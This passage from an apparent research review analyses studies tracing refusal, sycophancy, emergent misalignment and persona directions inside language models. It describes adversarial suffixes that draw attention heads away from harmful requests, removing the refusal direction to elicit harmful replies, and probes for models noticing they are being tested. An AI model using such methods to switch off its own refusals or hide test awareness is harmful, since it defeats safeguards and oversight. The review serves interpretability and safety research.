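Adding a scam feature at full strength to a whole prompt probably changes what the request appears to be about, so it isn't surprising that the model then refuses. It is more interesting that the gradient identified scams as relevant to a request that didn't mention them. Adding the scam feature to the hugging prompt would help test how specific this result is. If the model refused that too, the method might only be finding concepts that cause refusals in any prompt. The researchers found that randomly chosen features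 moved the projection less than their top features did, but most random features have nothing to do with harm.

The write-up gives replies for nine of the 15 features, three for each prompt, and doesn't report how many others failed. The danger feature, which ranked first for the payment prompt, isn't among the nine. The apocalypse feature is included, but the researchers added it at 1.5 times its maximum recorded activation. The model then insisted that it wasn't possible to create bacteria that would cause a global pandemic, which the user hadn't asked about.

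One weakness is that the researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily. Another is that they scored and steered each feature across the whole prompt, so the results can't show which words of the request mattered.

The lowest-ranked features for the hugging prompt included ones for social gestures, farewells, greetings and welcoming visitors. The researchers interpret these as harmless readings of a hug, but they don't report steering with them. Steering with such features on a request that the model refuses would be worth trying, because users often want to know what would have made the model answer.

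#### Reasons that may come afterwards

A commenter on the write-up suggested that the model may decide to refuse first and make up a reason afterwards. If so, the match between its stated reasons and the added features is weak evidence that the features shaped its replies. The researchers also steered with the refusal direction alone, which allows a rough check. That direction presumably contains nothing about hugs or bacteria, but the model still gave reasons that suited each prompt, mentioning consent when it refused to discuss hugging and infections when it refused to discuss the experiment. Its reply about the experiment was much like the one it gave with the death feature, and in both it warned that working with bacteria is extremely dangerous. The model could evidently have found that reason in the prompt. The refusal about sexually explicit content is better evidence that the feature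 shaped the reply, because steering with the direction alone produced nothing like it.

The same commenter examined the feature for complex causes and effects, which the researchers could not interpret. It seemed to be active at the ends of phrases about complicated processes with terrible outcomes, such as cancer or poisoning. If that is right, it would explain why the feature ranked high for the bacteria prompt, and the automatic label had left out the important part, the terrible outcomes.

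### Attention drawn away from the request

A clearer comparison uses the same harmful request, which the model refuses in one run and answers in another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues made this comparison by adding an adversarial suffix, text that stops the model from refusing, to the end of harmful requests. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one unchanged, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. The random text controls for the effect of adding any text.

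At the last token of the prompt, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the request stood alone or was followed by random text. When the adversarial suffix was added, the alignment was about as weak as on harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then projected each attention head's output onto the direction and picked out the eight heads that wrote most strongly along it on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' output along the direction. The heads normally attended mostly to the request, but with the suffix added, they attended less to it and more to the suffix.

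This suggests that the heads carry information about harm from the request to the end of the prompt, and that they carry less of it when the suffix draws their attention away from the request. That explanation is plausible, but Arditi and colleagues didn't test it by intervening on the heads. They could have kept the adversarial suffix, given the eight heads the same attention to the request as in the other runs, and checked whether the model refused again. It might not have, because heads that write strongly along a direction aren't necessarily essential for refusal. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one suffix and one model, which was small even by 2024 standards.

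Even without that test, the measurements support using this refusal direction as a target. In Qwen, it changed along with the reply, whereas in the older Vicuna experiment, directions for harmfulness hardly changed when a suffix stopped the model from refusing.

The same measurements point to a limitation of attribution graphs with frozen attention. Such a graph, built for the run with the suffix, could show that little information about harm reached the end of the prompt, but not that the suffix had redirected the heads, which is what someone investigating the failure would most want to know.

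### How many components write the direction

Siu and colleagues looked for a set of attention and MLP layers that accounts for the whole effect of the refusal direction, rather than only the largest contributors, such as the eight heads found in one model. They studied four models of up to 24 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the layer where removing the direction led to the most harmful replies, and considered every component before that layer.

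They began by removing the direction from the output of all these components, which suppresses refusals. Then they restored components one at a time, each time choosing the one that seemed to matter least. In the first stage, they judged this by the projection, which is quick to measure. In the second, they had the model reply to 463 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to count the harmful replies. They stopped when restoring any further component would have lowered the rate of harmful replies by more than five percentage points. The results below come from another 512 requests.

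| Model | Attention layers | MLP layers | Share of earlier components | Effect retained | Harmful replies when editing only the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The "effect retained" column compares editing the chosen set with removing the direction from the residual stream at the selected layer. Siu and colleagues call these sets sparse, but each contains 10 to 13 whole layers, and every attention layer contains many heads. In all four models, much of the set is a run of consecutive MLP layers just before the layer where they measured the direction.

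The last column is the best test in the study. It shows what happened when they removed the direction only from the components outside the set, so that the components inside it could still write along it. In Gemma and Phi there were almost no harmful replies, so the chosen components could apparently keep the refusals going by themselves. In Qwen there were still many, so the other components must also matter there. (A reply that is neither harmful nor a refusal would also lower these figures.)

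The largest individual contributions to the direction came from attention layers, while those from MLP layers were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen and Mistral, an attention layer seven to ten layers before the measurement contributed more than many later components. This fits the idea that attention brings information about harm to the end of the prompt and the MLP layers there build on it. However, Siu and colleagues didn't trace the information back to particular words.

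The component results seem fairly robust. Varying the two stopping thresholds changed the rate of harmful replies by at most five points, and breaking ties at random left a core of 8 to 12 components unchanged. However, the measurement layer appears to have been chosen using the same 512 requests on which the results are reported, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

Removing the refusal direction from every earlier component in Phi had the side effect of lowering the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22.4 percentage points. A lighter edit, confined to the chosen components and to the largest numbers in the direction, lowered it by only 2.0 points. Phi's refusal direction therefore seems to overlap with things the model needs for ordinary questions. An attribution that starts from this direction could credit components that have more to do with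 those questions than with refusing.

#### Is the direction concentrated in a few dimensions?

Siu and colleagues also claim that the refusal signal is concentrated in about half of an activation's numbers. They kept the largest 51–54% of the numbers in the direction, enough to account for 95% of its squared length. Editing the chosen components with only those numbers was nearly as effective as using all of them.

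This is much weaker evidence of concentration than it sounds. If the numbers in a direction followed a normal distribution, the largest 55% would account for 95% of the squared length, and Siu and colleagues describe the numbers as roughly normal, with heavy tails. An edit that uses 95% of the squared length should also remove most of the signal whether or not the direction is special.

The control randomly rotated the direction but not the activations, then kept the same number of the direction's largest entries. This suppressed few or no refusals. But rotating only the direction produces an unrelated direction, which should fail to suppress refusals even with all its entries. A better control would test whether the refusal direction needs fewer entries than directions for other concepts do.

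### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these refusals share a direction with safety refusals, a question Kazei had left open.

They used a language model to produce a final 213 sets of four matched prompts. In the example from their instructions, the two prompts the model should refuse ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, which it can't know, and a named person in the user's apartment building, which it shouldn't give out. The two it should answer ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. This controls for topic and wording far better than comparing dangerous requests with a general set of instructions. They kept a set only if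 all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the others, so the results may not apply to borderline requests.

Son and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained further on both knowledge refusals and safety refusals. At each layer, they calculated a direction for each kind of refusal as a difference in means. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the models, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The figures were similar for Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

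They define the shared direction as the one halfway between the two, and report that each has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it. These projections add nothing to the cosine similarities, because they follow from the angle between the two directions. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71 onto their shared direction.

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was right about 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals and their matched questions. A probe trained to recognise knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Part of this gap may come from the threshold rather than the direction, because a threshold that suits one kind of refusal can be wrong for the other. Attribution uses only the direction,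 so it may be less affected.

#### The heads behind the shared direction

Son and colleagues looked for the attention heads that contribute to the shared direction by comparing how much each head wrote along it on refused and answered prompts. In the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, the top heads were mostly in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma, they were spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through the layers.

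They then removed the top five heads in each model, which lowered the projection more than removing random heads did. They also raised the projection by copying the heads' activity into prompts that the model answers. These are real interventions, but the results were close to guaranteed, because they had picked the heads for writing along that direction. They don't report whether the models stopped refusing without these heads, or started refusing when they copied the activity over. Nor do they report effects on refusal for ten heads that they link to what sets knowledge refusals apart.

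The location of the heads in Llama and Qwen also fits poorly with the explanation that Son and colleagues prefer. They propose that a model first decides to refuse and then, in its last layers, determines whether the reason is ignorance or safety. But the heads are in the last fifth of the model, so they can't produce the similarity between the two refusal directions that is already present in its first half. They may instead help to word the refusal. This would fit with the shared direction in the Llama model's final layer, which favours tokens such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure".

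There is behavioural evidence for a partly shared direction, but not yet for the heads. Adding either the knowledge-refusal direction or the safety-refusal direction generally made the models refuse more of the questions they had previously answered. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In one published example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made the model talk about uncertainty, while adding the part specific to safety refusals made it talk about safety.

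### How training changes the components

If models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, the components that produce refusals might depend on the kind of fine-tuning. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate example replies. The second was the same, except that the examples also included reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), used pairs of better and worse replies.

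The comparison doesn't isolate the training method as well as claimed. The preference data covered 11,179 prompts, while ordinary fine-tuning used 20,000, so the models differed in both training data and method.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated refusal directions for all the models, but they didn't trace back from them. Their target, $\mathcal{L}$, was the logit of a refusing token minus the logit of a complying one. They replaced a component's activation on a harmful request with its activation on a harmless one, and measured

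$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

For example, if the target is 6 on the harmful request and −4 on the harmless one, and the replacement lowers the 6 to 3, then $\Delta$ is 0.3. $\Delta$ is positive when the component supports refusing and negative when it works against refusing.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reasoning | Preference pairs |
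|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | A head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP, layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over MLP layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP, layer 39 (−0.44) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | Late MLP layers support refusing | MLP, layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP, layer 32 (+0.48) |

They conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal in every model. A single MLP layer stands out in each of the three models, but it supports refusing in Llama and works against it in Gemma and Qwen, so the evidence that the mechanism is the same is weak.

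The token target is a particular worry for the Gemma and Qwen versions, which write out their reasoning before they refuse, so their first token can't begin a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues removed the reasoning before they classified the replies, but they don't make clear where in the text they compared the logits.

Their search also favoured late layers. They first patched the whole residual stream at each layer, then examined components only in the five layers with the largest effects. A late patch replaces nearly everything that determines the next token, so late layers will usually have the largest effects, regardless of what earlier layers did.

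Some of the rankings are also unstable. Resampling the prompts for Gemma produced new rankings whose average correlation with the original was only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after preference training, but 0.93 with reasoning. The replies varied too, as two runs of one Gemma model with the same settings gave different verdicts on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

#### Steering at the layers and heads they found

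Nguyen and colleagues compared steering towards refusal at the layers where patching had the largest effects with steering at earlier layers, where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning, steering at the earlier layers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Qwen showed a similar gap after ordinary fine-tuning, but steering at the earlier layers also cut its MMLU score from 59.0% to 30.0%, so it may have given fewer harmful replies partly because steering damaged the model.

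This suggests that the layers with the most influence on a refusing token aren't the best places to change the decision. But the comparison wasn't quite fair. If the researchers steered with the vectors as they define them, the vectors were longest in the layers selected for long directions. Activations are also usually smaller in earlier layers, so the same setting would have given a stronger push there.

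Steering individual heads mostly failed. In Gemma, steering one head towards refusal after ordinary fine-tuning barely affected jailbreaks, and steering another away from refusal after preference training slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. In Llama, steering the head in layer 30 made the model output the word "I" over and over. But in one example, the model merely repeated the user's prompt with the steering strength set to zero, which should have had no effect. The intervention was probably faulty, so the Llama result is weak evidence about what the head does.

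### What holds across models

The best-supported finding is that features for particular kinds of harm help cause refusals. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* produced refusals by adding such features to Gemma. Yeo and colleagues reversed harm features in Gemma and Llama, which weakened the models' refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies by suppressing harm features. The three studies found the features in different ways, and all tested their effects by changing them inside the model.

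There is also fairly consistent evidence that attention writes much of the refusal direction, from the heads in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.8B and from the four models that Siu and colleagues studied. MLP layers are prominent in the results of Nguyen and colleagues, but this doesn't contradict the evidence for attention, because neither their search nor that of Siu and colleagues could have found the other's components. Siu and colleagues considered nothing after layer 18, while the largest effects that Nguyen and colleagues report were in layer 29 or later.

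Refusal rarely seems to depend on just a few attention heads. Llama 2 still refused without the six heads that Arditi and Obeso had identified, and Siu and colleagues had to edit at least ten whole layers to reproduce the full effect. The signal may be especially spread out in Gemma 2 9B, where Son and colleagues found the top heads scattered through the model and Nguyen and colleagues mostly found many components with similar effects. A short list of heads is therefore a poor guide to what would stop a refusal, even if every head on it contributes.

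For the request about the colleague's phone, it is a reasonable guess that attention heads carry something about secrecy to the end of the prompt and write it along the refusal direction. The individual steps have some support, but none of the five studies in this section tested the whole path on a refused request by tracing the projection back to particular features, removing them, and reading the new reply.

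## Suggestions, false claims and other decisions

Refusal is an unusually easy decision to trace. It is usually clear whether a model has refused, many models open their refusals with the same few words, and a researcher can get a refusal by asking for something dangerous. Recommendations are harder to trace. An assistant asked to choose among five laptops may not name one until the third paragraph, and may attach so many conditions that readers disagree about whether it made a recommendation.

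The same calculations apply to recommendations, since a projection is the same kind of number whatever its direction represents. Most of the extra work is showing that the direction represents the recommendation rather than its subject or tone.

### Tracing a suggestion to see a doctor

Suppose a user mentions a cough that has lasted five weeks, and the assistant suggests seeing a doctor rather than waiting. A researcher might trace that suggestion as follows. This is only a proposed design, and all its numbers are invented.

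The researcher first needs pairs of contrasting prompts. Changing only "five weeks" to "five days" keeps the topic and length the same. But if every pair differs in duration, the direction will partly represent duration, and the trace will lead back to "weeks" whether or not the suggestion depended on it. So different pairs should change different details, such as blood, fever or the user's age, and the pairs should cover many complaints.

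Even then, the direction might represent how serious the complaint is, just as a refusal direction might represent harm. Exceptions help to separate seriousness from the decision to suggest a doctor. For example, the assistant might suggest that a user with worrying symptoms wait for an appointment they already have tomorrow, but that a user with a mild cold see a doctor to get a note for work.

The labels should come from what the model suggested in its complete replies. In many replies, it will suggest seeing a doctor only if the cough lasts another week. Those replies need a separate category, because adding them to either group would make the direction less distinct.

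It would be quicker to instruct the model to recommend doctors in one run and not to in another. Researchers at Anthropic find persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, in much this way. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using five pairs of system prompts that encourage or suppress a trait, asking 20 questions under each, and comparing activations averaged over the replies. This gives clean labels, but the direction may partly represent following the instruction, and the suggestion about the cough involved no such instruction.

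Close matching matters because the difference of interest can be tiny. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 different personas in the same social situations, and the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They subtracted a neutral run's activation for the same situation, which removes whatever the two runs share.

#### Finding where the suggestion forms

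The last token before the reply is often a good place to measure activations for a refusal. To find where to measure for a suggestion, such as seeing a doctor, the researcher can cut the reply off at several points, have the model continue it 100 times from each, and count how many continuations make the suggestion.

| Reply so far | Continuations that suggest a doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
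| "Most coughs clear up on their own," | 55% |
| "Most coughs clear up on their own, but" | 92% |
| "Most coughs clear up on their own, but five weeks is" | 97% |

The big rise comes with "but", and the model computes that word at the comma before it, so the researcher should measure the projection at the comma. A trace from the end of the prompt would explain only why the model leaned towards a doctor 60% of the time.

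The table also shows a limit on what any trace can explain. If "but" had a probability of 50% at the comma, the other continuations must suggest a doctor only 18% of the time, since 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 18% = 55%. Whether the response suggested a doctor therefore depended heavily on the software's random draw. Attribution can explain why "but" was likely, but not why the software drew it.

Replies also have their turning points at different words, so comparing activations at those points would mix the effect of the suggestion with differences between the words. One solution is to start every reply with "My suggestion is to" and measure the activations at "to". This changes what the model would have written, so the researcher then has to check that the direction also works at the comma in the natural reply.

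Averaging over the whole reply avoids choosing a position, and in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers leave last-token directions out of their steering tests partly because such probes had done worse than averages in an earlier benchmark. An average is also easy to trace. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the target is

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r \cdot x_t,$$

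and each component's contribution is the average of its contributions at the separate tokens. This suits flattery, which can run through a whole reply, better than a suggestion made in one sentence. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of how training examples affect a model, found that a signal visible at the few tokens that carried a behaviour disappeared in the gradient for the whole response.

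The end of the prompt is still worth trying first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), projections at the last prompt token predict how strongly a trait will appear in the reply. Xu (2026) found in *As X, Do Y* that when a prompt gives a model both a role and a task, their effects simply add up at the last prompt token and the first two tokens of the reply, in early to middle layers.

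#### Changing the suggestion and not just the tone

After calculating a direction, the researcher adds it to the activations on new prompts. A sensible amount to add is the gap between the two groups' average projections, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses as its unit. If the projection averages 6 when the model suggests seeing a doctor and 2 when it suggests waiting, the amount should be about 4.

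The reply may then become more serious and apologetic but still suggest that the user wait, in which case the direction represents tone. Someone who reads only the suggestion could judge this better than someone who reads the whole reply. The model might also start recommending professionals for everything. If the same push makes it recommend a plumber for a dripping tap, the direction represents deferring to experts in general.

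Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but if "see a doctor" was always option A in the prompts used to find the direction, pushing the activations along it may favour the letter "A" rather than the advice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by keeping a direction fixed and changing how the answers are encoded. The researcher could similarly swap the two options and check whether the push still favours "see a doctor".

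Tracing back is worthwhile only after that. The researcher calculates each feature's contribution to the projection on the five-week prompt and subtracts its contribution on the five-day prompt. Features for coughs should largely cancel, and features for long duration should remain. If removing the duration features lowers the projection and the model now suggests waiting, those features are a cause of its original suggestion.

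### Misalignment and character traits

No published study appears to have traced a recommendation in this way. The closest work is on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

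For each copy, they calculated a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies, averaging the activations over each reply. They then ran the original model and replaced one attention head's output at a time with the fine-tuned copy's. They measured how far each replacement turned the activation at layer 23, on the last token of the prompt, towards the direction. They kept the five heads out of 368 with the largest effects for each copy, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

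To test the heads, they gave the fine-tuned copies the original model's outputs for those five heads and had them write complete replies.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced | Share of the shift from the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

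The last column is their average for the turn that the five heads caused together, divided by their average for the full difference between the original model and the copy. In the medical copy, the heads accounted for the smallest share of the difference, and replacing them helped least. We would expect this if the direction matters to the behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

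This is the best evidence so far that tracing from a direction can find causes of something other than refusal, but it has clear limits. The generation test used only nine prompts, and the search covered attention heads but not MLP layers. All the replies used to compute the directions came from the medical copy. The study compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so it shows what fine-tuning changed, not which part of a prompt led to a bad reply. At the last prompt token, the cosine similarity with the direction had risen by less than 0.09, so much of the misalignment may develop while the model writes.

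Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors for six traits, including sycophancy, evil and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found the attention layer after which each vector's direction changed little, then scored each head in that layer by projecting its output directly onto the persona vector computed from the layer's output. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for every trait. They then used system prompts to bring out the traits in Qwen. Zeroing the high-scoring heads in three layers sharply weakened the traits, but zeroing random heads didn't.

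These heads clearly help to express a persona, but they contribute equally to evil and humour, so they can't explain why a reply was evil rather than funny. Because system prompts induced the traits, the heads may carry any instruction about character. Izawa and colleagues wanted a better place to steer, and finding the heads is enough for that. An explanation would also have to identify what the heads read.

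*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, which Qin and colleagues presented at the same 2026 conference, goes further towards an explanation. Haseeb and Tahir credit it as the first to trace a persona direction for behaviour that spans many tokens. The paper describes three steps, in which the model gathers information about the character, combines it into a stable intention and turns that into words. On this account, models drift out of character when the signal for the character is present but too weak to override the default assistant. Strengthening the signal kept them in character for longer.

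### Sycophancy and other false claims

Researchers have mostly traced sycophancy from the model's answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares runs with and without user feedback, and uses attribution patching to score components by their effect on the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. It lists the components for giving in to pressure separately from those for updating on evidence. A search for a sycophancy direction needs the same distinction, because comparing replies in which the model changed its answer with those in which it didn't would mix the two behaviors. Good reasoning could then appear in a trace as a cause of sycophancy.

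*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophantic answers to the words of the prompt. The researchers gave five models multiple-choice questions along with an invented expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. They used integrated gradients to assign credit for the chosen letter's logit to parts of the prompt, and measured what share of the positive credit went to the text about the expert rather than the question. This share was higher for sycophantic answers than for resistant ones in 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. Within the text about the expert, the claim ("The correct answer is A") got more credit than the expert's credentials.

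Some of this probably follows from the choice of target, which is the logit of a letter in the claim when the model agrees with the expert and the logit of a different letter when it resists. A model that merely copied letters would produce the same pattern, with little attributed to the credentials because they don't name an option. A direction for deferring to the user or an expert would be the same target for both kinds of answer.

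They also built a steering vector from the most heavily credited tokens. In the best case, it lowered sycophantic answers from 96% to 25%. But a model choosing at random among four letters would also agree with the expert 25% of the time, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the model resisted.

A single letter is a poor target when the behaviour is a paragraph of unwarranted agreement. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from the whole reply instead. They sample a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and take the gradients of each reply's log-loss (its negative log-probability), $g_t$ for the bad reply and $g'_t$ for the good one, at token $t$ of the prompt. With $\bar a$ for the average activation over many prompts, a feature with vector $d_i$ scores

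$$-\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Both replies follow the same prompt, so they share the activation $a_t$ and only their gradients differ. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and raising it by one unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.5 and raises the loss on the good one by 0.1. The score is −(−0.5 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.2, which estimates how much the feature shifted the model towards the bad reply over the good one.

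They used 35 pairs of replies from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes inappropriately validated a simulated user's beliefs. Steering with many of the top 100 features changed these behaviours. Fewer features had this effect among the 100 whose activations differed most from those in a well-behaved model.

Using the same prompt for both replies controls well for topic and would suit the suggestion about the cough, but it doesn't control for tone. The top feature was the same in both experiments, and steering with it made the text aggressive and incendiary. The steering may have led to misaligned replies because it changed what the model decided, or because a grader will mark almost any incendiary reply as misaligned.

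Some false claims do result from a few words in the prompt, and an ordinary attribution graph can then be enough to trace them. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, though it answered correctly without the persona. In the graph, "preschool student" led to features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a feature for "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed.

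Adding one of the child features made the model say it was five years old when asked its age, but this doesn't test whether the feature caused the false "I don't know". Kauvar tested the difficulty feature more directly. The preschooler persona normally gives the square root of 25, but adding the difficulty feature made it more likely to decline. These results are preliminary and come from one graph.

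### Directions that researchers have only monitored or steered

Most work on behaviour directions does not include tracing. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures and steers altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorts 53 traits into those that two models already show, those that steering can bring out and those that resist steering. The list includes 17 traits of clinicians, so it might include a trait close to suggesting a doctor. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks directions during training, which is a different kind of tracing.

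Jain and colleagues show that a direction that steers well may still be a bad target for tracing. They studied three supposed kinds of sycophancy, based on warmth, flattery and avoiding conflict. Adding eight directions for flattery to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing such directions from sycophantic runs had at most about 6% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. If the behaviour doesn't depend on a direction, whatever causes the activations to project onto it may not cause the behaviour. However, they removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, so the signal could have reached the output through other tokens.

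Tracing a model's awareness of being tested would be especially useful, because developers want to know which details of a test reveal that it is a test. No upstream tracing of this awareness seems to exist, and the probes may not yet be good enough for it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe's scores on Olmo3-32B Think correlated at most about 0.17 with a judge's ratings, and a random direction did about as well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that telling a model whether it was in an evaluation changed its behaviour more than steering did. For now, editing the suspicious details of a test and watching what changes is probably more informative than tracing from a direction.

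*Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that can report when someone has added a vector to its activations. Different added vectors gradually rotated towards a shared detection direction over the layers. Removing attention heads hardly changed how often the model detected the vectors, and the researchers conclude that no small group of heads is necessary for detection. Tracing back from the shared direction might therefore produce a long list of small contributions.

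### Causes in the model's own text

A gradient can't pass back through the random draw that picks each token, so a trace from late in a long answer ends partly in text that the model wrote itself. If the graph freezes attention and has no error nodes, the projection splits into

$$P = \sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} c_j + \sum_{j \in \text{reply so far}} c_j,$$

apart from constant terms, where $c_j$ is the contribution that starts at token $j$.

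Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and writes "A cough of more than three weeks needs checking" before suggesting that the user see a doctor. A trace from the suggestion might give that sentence 70% of the credit and the user's words "five weeks" 20%. This would be correct but incomplete, because the model probably wrote the sentence in response to "five weeks". To check this, the researcher would need to run a second trace from that sentence.

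The effect of deleting the sentence can depend on whether the model is allowed to continue reasoning. If it has to give its suggestion immediately, it might recommend a doctor in 8 of 20 attempts instead of 19. If it can continue reasoning, it might write a similar sentence and recommend a doctor in 18. (These numbers are also invented.) The first result would show that the sentence affects the suggestion, and the second that the model would probably have made the same suggestion without that particular sentence.

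Several findings suggest that this route through text matters. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan had to add a harm direction at every step of the response to cause refusals. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds that models may not mention the influence of their own reasoning, so asking them about it is no substitute for editing the text. The study also projects the models' later explanations onto directions for sycophancy, evil and dishonesty, but this measures how the models represent the explanations, not what caused them.

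Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method would miss such causes because it scores features only at the prompt's tokens. One could extend it to the part of the reply that two samples share, for example by treating "Most coughs clear up on their own," as part of the prompt and comparing different continuations.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that drifted from its usual assistant character into a persona called Aura. Holding the model to the assistant character along one direction in its activations while it wrote had almost no effect on its activations along that direction while it read the user's messages. The persona seemed to be active only while the model was writing, so it is unclear how it persisted from one reply to the next. A researcher could trace the persona direction back from the first token of a new reply to see whether the signal comes from the model's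 earlier replies or from the user's messages, and then check by rewriting the passages it appears to come from.
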